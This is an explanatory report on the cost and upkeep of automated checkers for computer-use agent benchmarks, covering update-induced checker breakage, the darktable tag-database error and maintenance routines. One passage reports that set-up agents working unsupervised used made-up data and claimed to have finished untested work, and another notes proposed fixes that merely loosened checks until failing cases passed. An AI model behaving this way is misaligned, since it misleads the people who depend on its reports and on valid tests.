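OpenComputer is the clearest sign that AI has reduced the labour of writing checks. At OSWorld's rate of two hours per check, the checks for OpenComputer's 1,000 tasks would have taken about 2,000 hours, and the starting states another 1,000. Wei and colleagues automated both, along with the task descriptions. They don't report how many hours their team spent or what the models cost to run, so the net saving is unknown.

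People still had to check whether the checkers worked by grading 120 runs, or about 830 separate judgments at the benchmark's average of 6.9 checks per task. This work grows slowly as a benchmark expands, because a random sample of 120 runs measures an error rate about as precisely for 10,000 tasks as for 1,000.

Correcting every wrong verdict requires inspecting far more runs than the sample contains. If 6% of verdicts are wrong, an agent's results on 1,000 tasks contain about 60 mistakes, and the sample includes only a few of them.

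Gym-Anything covers more software by using a less direct check. Its AI agents set up 200 applications and wrote more than 10,000 tasks, which a vision-language model scores using a checklist. The model also receives facts that the agent being tested can't see, such as the location of a tumour in a medical scan. These facts help it recognise a wrong answer, but a screenshot may still not show the relevant state.

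When they worked unsupervised, the agents used made-up data in place of real datasets, left programs on the wrong screen, and reported finishing work they hadn't tested. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore had a separate agent check the screenshots and logs from each set-up and send back problems to fix. This reduces the need for human review, but the agents doing the set-up and the checking were instances of the same models and may have missed the same problems.

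*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that AI was less useful for designing tasks. Tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic files, combined unrelated operations, or left the scoring open to exploitation by not accounting for valid solutions. The team used these proposals as a source of ideas, while trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks.

Two people also tried out each task. If each took the median time of 1.6 hours, testing alone required about 350 hours for the 108 tasks. Checkers that take less work to build don't reduce that time, since people still have to do the tasks.

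### A budget for 100 tasks

The budget below compares four kinds of checker for ten applications with ten tasks each. All the figures are illustrative assumptions, although the hour for each starting state and the two hours for an ordinary check come from OSWorld. The budget covers the first release but not later upkeep.

Some of the labour is the same for every method. Suppose each application takes eight hours to install and fill with basic data, and each task takes one hour to design, one to prepare and one for a second person to review. For 10 applications and 100 tasks, the shared labour is 10 × 8 + 100 × 3 = 380 hours.

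If a method needs a hours of preparation per application, w hours to write each check and t hours to test it, then

added hours = 10a + 100(w + t)

| Method | Preparation per application (a) | Writing per task (w) | Testing per task (t) | Added hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | 40 | 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,380 |
| State queries | 16 | 2 | 1 | 460 | 840 |
| Output-file checks | 4 | 2 | 1 | 340 | 720 |
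| Screenshot judge | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 160 | 540 |

The figures for hooks include a week per application to compile it and learn its code, plus extra testing time because someone has to replay events in the live program. The judge's testing time covers two people spending half an hour each grading one run per task.

Suppose a coding agent halves the preparation and writing time but not the testing or the shared work. Hooks then take 980 hours in total, state queries 660, output-file checks 600 and the judge 510. The gap between hooks and the judge shrinks from 840 hours to 470. If coding agents eventually eliminate preparation and writing time, the remaining difference will be in testing.

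The judge initially saves 180 hours of labour compared with output-file checks, but repeated use can erase that saving. If people review a fifth of its verdicts at 15 minutes each, every pass through the benchmark adds five hours of work. The saving is gone after 36 passes, such as three attempts by each of 12 agents.

A builder can combine methods. In the earlier count of MCPWorld's tasks, the proof of the final outcome was in files for 72%, in memory for 22% and in passing events for 6%. If the 100 tasks split the same way, and five applications need state queries and three need hooks, then under the original assumptions file checks take 256 hours, queries 146 and hooks 156. Shared work brings the total to 938 hours, about a third less than using hooks for everything. The checks for the six event tasks take 26 hours each, compared with about 3.6 hours for each file check.

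## Keeping checks valid when applications are updated

An accurate checker can start giving wrong results when developers update the application. Yan and colleagues describe checks on the interface as "especially fragile to interface modifications" and present their hooks as independent of what the screen shows. A hook does still work after a button moves, but developers also rename functions and rearrange databases, which can break a hook. Yan and colleagues don't report running their hooks on a second version of any application.

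### What an update can break

An update affects a check only if it changes something the check relies on. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) makes this point about the stored instructions that AI agents use to operate software. It lists moved web addresses, altered settings, replaced programming interfaces and rearranged data among the changes that can break those instructions. A check for Anki's "Chemistry" deck could break in similar ways.

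| What the check uses | Change that breaks it | Effect on the Anki check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | A button moves | Correct clicks no longer match the recording |
| Screenshots | A redesign hides the result | The judge overlooks the deck |
| Accessibility tree | Developers rename a label | The search for the old text finds nothing |
| Saved file | The file's format or location changes | The script can't read the collection |
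| Database | The schema (the arrangement of tables and fields) changes | The query asks for a table that has moved |
| Documented interface | Developers withdraw or rename a request | Anki rejects the request |
| Hook | Developers rename a function, change its arguments or stop using it | The hook can't attach, reads the wrong value or never fires |

The internals that change least are usually the ones that people or software outside the application depend on. New versions usually have to open documents that people saved years ago, and add-ons and scripts rely on documented interfaces. A private function has no outside users, so a developer can rename, split or delete it at any time. MCPWorld's annotators searched the source code for the function that marks completion, which will often be private. A check tied to such a function may need repair more often than a screenshot judge, which usually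 still works after a button moves. Nobody appears to have measured how often each kind of check breaks.

If an update removes a function, the breakage is easy to notice because the hook can't attach and the builder sees an error. A hook that attaches normally but never fires, because the application now does the job another way, is harder to notice. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) describes a QGIS task in which the agent colours a map of countries by GDP, in bands of equal width. In version 3.10, the agent has to build eleven bands through a long chain of calls. Version 3.44 has an operation that creates all of them from a single width. A hook on the function that adds one band might never fire in the newer version, even if the function still exists under the same name. A check that counts the bands in the saved project could accept both methods.

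### The darktable case

In the darktable task described earlier, OpenComputer's checker looked for the tag names in library.db instead of data.db and marked the agent as failing when it didn't find the table. But the agent, based on Kimi K2.6, had completed the task in 53 steps.

The checker wrongly failed four criteria: one required the tag to exist, and the other three required each image to have it. A perfect run would have passed only six of the ten checks, so it would have scored 0.6 and counted as incomplete.

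Wei and colleagues found the error by comparing the checker's results with those of a model judge that had reviewed the agent's actions and screenshots. The judge found that the agent had created the tag while all three images were selected, and it marked all ten criteria as met. A comparison step then attributed the four disagreements to the checker. The judge could detect the error because its screenshots didn't depend on where darktable stores its tags.

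After the repair, the first check searched data.db and the other three combined the two databases, as in the query shown earlier. The system also corrected the module's documentation. The commands that tasks use to call these checks stayed the same, so the tasks needed no changes. When the repaired checker ran on the same frozen final state, all ten criteria passed. This repair was one of the 68 counted earlier.

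The darktable checker was probably already wrong when an AI agent wrote it, although Wei and colleagues give the case as an example of an application's schema drifting away from what a checker assumes. darktable (2016) announced the separate database for tags, styles and presets in the release notes for version 2.2.0, more than nine years before OpenComputer appeared. The agent perhaps relied on old code or documentation. Keeping darktable at one version would not have helped, because the check would have failed in the same way on every run.

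Treating a missing table as a test result can also favour the agent. If the task were to delete a tag, a checker that treated the missing-table error as "tag not found" would pass an agent that did nothing.

Testing the four checks only on wrong runs would also have missed the error, which only a run known to be correct could reveal. The checks rejected everything, so they would have correctly rejected an idle agent and every near miss.

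*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that could limit both the repair work and the misplaced blame. Each application has an adapter that translates its state into a shared format, and the checks read only that format. If darktable moved its tags again, a builder would repair one adapter instead of every check that mentions a tag. The system also marks a run as invalid, rather than failed, when a set-up or environment fault spoils it. The tasks change from round to round, but the paper doesn't test the adapters across versions of an application.

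### The same checks on four releases

Wu and colleagues show that a benchmark can span several application versions without hooks. Their Deskif-Bench has 255 tasks in Writer, Impress, Inkscape, Blender, QGIS and FreeCAD, and it runs each task on four releases of its application, ranging for example from LibreOffice 6.4 to 24.8 and from Blender 2.79 to 4.2. A script checks the file the agent saved, using the same code and tolerances for every release.

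Writer and Impress are both part of LibreOffice, so the benchmark covers 20 releases of five programs. For a hook-based version, someone would have to test every hook in each release and repair any that no longer worked.

To keep the checks valid across releases, the builders described each task by its result instead of by menus or buttons. They confirmed that each checker accepted a reference file and rejected altered versions that broke the task's requirements. They also dropped any task whose result one of the releases could not produce.

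They then gave two models three attempts at each task and counted a task as complete if any attempt passed. The agents used the applications' programming interfaces instead of the screen. Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six applications. In QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 41% to 69%.

Part of that rise could come from the checkers. A checker written for recent files might reject correct files from an older release, making the older software seem harder to use. The reference files don't fully rule this out, because checker authors could make them with a separate library instead of the application. But the agents' behaviour supports Wu and colleagues' explanation that the newer interfaces are easier to use. QGIS's toolbox grew from 272 ready-made operations to 440, and Haiku needed an average of 21.2 operations per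 task instead of 30.4. A direct test would be to save a correct result in each of the four releases and run the checker on those files.

This independence from the interface limits what the benchmark can test. When Wu and colleagues reused tasks from OSWorld and OpenComputer, they discarded those that only changed the display, such as setting the zoom to 150%. They also discarded tasks about temporary states, such as reopening the slide panel in Impress or placing the cursor in a paragraph. By the earlier count, about 28% of MCPWorld's tasks leave their evidence of completion outside saved files, so a benchmark built this way would have to drop or rewrite them.

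### Pinning an application's version

Most builders avoid updates by pinning the application to one version. They usually store it with its operating system in a container or virtual machine image. Dong and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders pin and publish the system image, the application versions and the software that connects the agent to the computer.

Pinning an application to one version protects every kind of check. If Anki never changes, its buttons stay where they are, and its accessibility labels are as stable as its function names. A benchmark with pinned applications therefore has little reason to choose hooks for their resistance to redesigns. This removes much of the advantage that Yan and colleagues claim, since their own applications run in a fixed container. Reading internals still helps with differences within one version, such as a resized window, a scrolled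 list or an agent that doesn't use the screen.

A container doesn't pin everything a task depends on. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 command-line tasks run in containers. Reviewers had checked it extensively before release, but within months its public trackers listed more than 50 open defect reports. The audit led to repairs in 28 tasks, and 43% of those had broken at least partly because something outside the task had changed, such as a software package, a public interface or a web page. The repair was to remove the dependency where possible and pin it otherwise.

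The other drawback of pinning is that the benchmark gradually falls behind the software people use. Deskif-Bench's results suggest that a benchmark that had stayed on QGIS 3.10 would give Haiku about half the success rate it achieves on 3.44. Wu and colleagues didn't test agents that click, so the gap could be smaller or larger for them.

Updating a pinned application can also affect the starting data. According to darktable's release notes, version 2.2 preserves a user's edits when it upgrades from 2.0, but the user can't then go back to 2.0. A builder who opens the only copy of a benchmark's starting library in the new version may be unable to reproduce older results. Keeping a separate, untouched copy for each version is safer.

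### What it took to repair OSWorld

XLANG Lab gives the fullest account of this kind of upkeep. OSWorld's builders had spent hundreds of hours maintaining the benchmark after its release in April 2024, but by July 2025 they had still collected over 300 pieces of feedback, many from companies that used it. Based on the earlier estimate of about 1,600 hours for the repairs, they spent an average of about five hours on each piece of feedback.

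The faults fell into several groups:

- **Changed websites.** Sites altered their page structure or addresses, and some removed features. For example, the internet speed test site speedtest.net stopped offering a file export that one task required.
- **Blocked access.** Sites showed tests meant to stop automated visitors or refused connections from certain places.
- **Expired dates.** Booking tasks stopped working as time passed, so the team extended some booking windows from four months to at least eight.
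- **Unclear instructions.** One task asked for a green background without saying which shades counted.
- **Strict checks.** Some scripts rejected equivalent spreadsheet formulas or harmless differences in formatting.
- **Slow set-up.** Some scripts pressed keys before LibreOffice had finished loading, so the task began in the wrong state.

XLANG Lab doesn't say how many reports belonged to each group, so the share caused by updates is unknown. But most of its examples of outside change involve live websites, as one would expect, since the benchmark's desktop programs are in a stored virtual machine and can't update unless somebody allows it. Unclear instructions and strict checks would have needed repair even if no software had changed.

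To keep scores comparable, the team changed the checkers where it could and the tasks only when necessary. In some web tasks, the checker now reads the page's address instead of its structure. Addresses probably change less often, but the team reports that those of Apple's product comparison page and Chrome's settings pages did change. The team also added a field that marks tasks likely to break again and published a log of its fixes.

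People who found a fault often fixed it in their own copy of the benchmark without reporting it, and some changed tasks in ways that raised their scores. Different groups were then publishing results for different benchmarks under the same name. XLANG Lab responded by offering to run agents itself and list the results separately.

#### What has changed since 2025

In 2025, XLANG Lab was already planning to replace some live websites with controlled copies. *OSWORLD 2.0*, released in June 2026, does this on a large scale with its self-hosted services. Its fixed release tags identify the exact tasks, code, websites and machine image, and it treats scores as comparable only within one release. Layout changes on a live site can no longer break the tasks that use copies, but the copies will gradually look less like the current sites.

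OSWorld still needed upkeep after its 2025 repairs. All the OSWorld errors in Dong and colleagues' audit came from the repaired version. Stronger agents find more valid solutions that a checker doesn't recognise, so a checker can become less accurate even when the application stays the same.

AI now does part of the search for faulty tasks. In Buchanan and colleagues' audit of Terminal-Bench, AI agents gathered bug reports and records of earlier runs, proposed a cause for each fault and drafted a repair for a person to review. Measured against the final list of 28 repaired tasks, the system had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures are consistent with the system flagging 35 tasks, 20 of them on the list, and missing eight. They may overstate its accuracy because the system helped to produce the list. It can narrow down where people need to look, but a person still has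 to approve the repairs.

### A maintenance routine

Builders should first record what each score depends on, including the versions of the tasks, checkers, applications, system image, any websites and the software that runs the agent. Ma and colleagues set a good example by naming the dated release of OSWorld 2.0 they used and the exact version of Claude Code that hosted their tools. Builders should also note which function, table, label or file each check reads, so that they can search an application's release notes for those items. darktable announced the new location of its tags in a single line, which is easy to overlook unless someone knows that a check depends on that location.

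#### Replaying known runs

Before any agent uses the updated application, the builder should replay the correct runs, the do-nothing run and the near misses used to test the original checker. Buchanan and colleagues found that replaying runs works better than asking models to spot outside changes. Their cheaper model auditors agreed poorly on which tasks such changes had broken, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41, so the team relied on rerunning each task's reference solution. A replay can still miss a change that affects only other valid solutions, so it is worth keeping correct runs that take different routes.

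Testing a check against incorrect runs matters most after a repair, because the repaired check may now accept them. Some fixes proposed for Terminal-Bench only loosened a condition until the failing case passed, without addressing the cause.

Replaying is harder for hooks than for file checks, because the actions have to happen again in the live application. If the known run is a recording of mouse clicks, like those MCPWorld's annotators made, a moved button can break the replay even though the hook still works. Builders can reduce this problem by scripting some known runs through the application's programming interface, but they still need at least one run through the graphical interface to confirm that the hook fires for agents that click.

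#### Reporting checker errors

The benchmark should count checks that couldn't run separately from the agent's failures. Let P be the number of passes, F the number of failures and E the number of tasks with a checker error. If the errors can't be resolved, the agent's success rate lies between

P / (P + F + E) and (P + E) / (P + F + E)

assuming the other verdicts are right. With 600 passes, 350 failures and 50 errors, the range is 60% to 65%. Leaving out the 50 tasks would give 63.2%, but that figure could mislead if the errors cluster in one application that the agent finds especially hard or easy. It is better to repair the check and score the saved final state again.

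#### Publishing changes to scores

Repairing a benchmark can change its leaderboard. When Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on the old and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points for some agents, and agents moved by up to three places. The order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard and they could rarely solve them.

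A builder who changes the application and the checker together should report the two effects separately:

total change = (old runs, new checker − old runs, old checker) + (new runs, new checker − old runs, new checker)

Suppose an agent scored 60% before the update. Rescoring its old runs with the repaired checker gives 64%, and new runs on the updated application give 70%. The repair accounts for 4 points of the 10-point increase, and the other 6 come from the updated application and chance differences between runs.

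*DeepFact* (2026), which describes a benchmark for checking the facts in research reports, recommends a similar policy. Under this policy, the benchmark's maintainers publish a log of accepted changes, and every result is labeled with the benchmark version. To compare results over time, researchers either use a frozen version or rescore old outputs under a stated version.

To rescore a run, the builder has to keep its final files and, for state queries, a copy of the machine with the application still open. A repaired hook can't fire on a run that has already ended, so a builder who uses hooks has to either keep a detailed log of events from every run or run the agents again.
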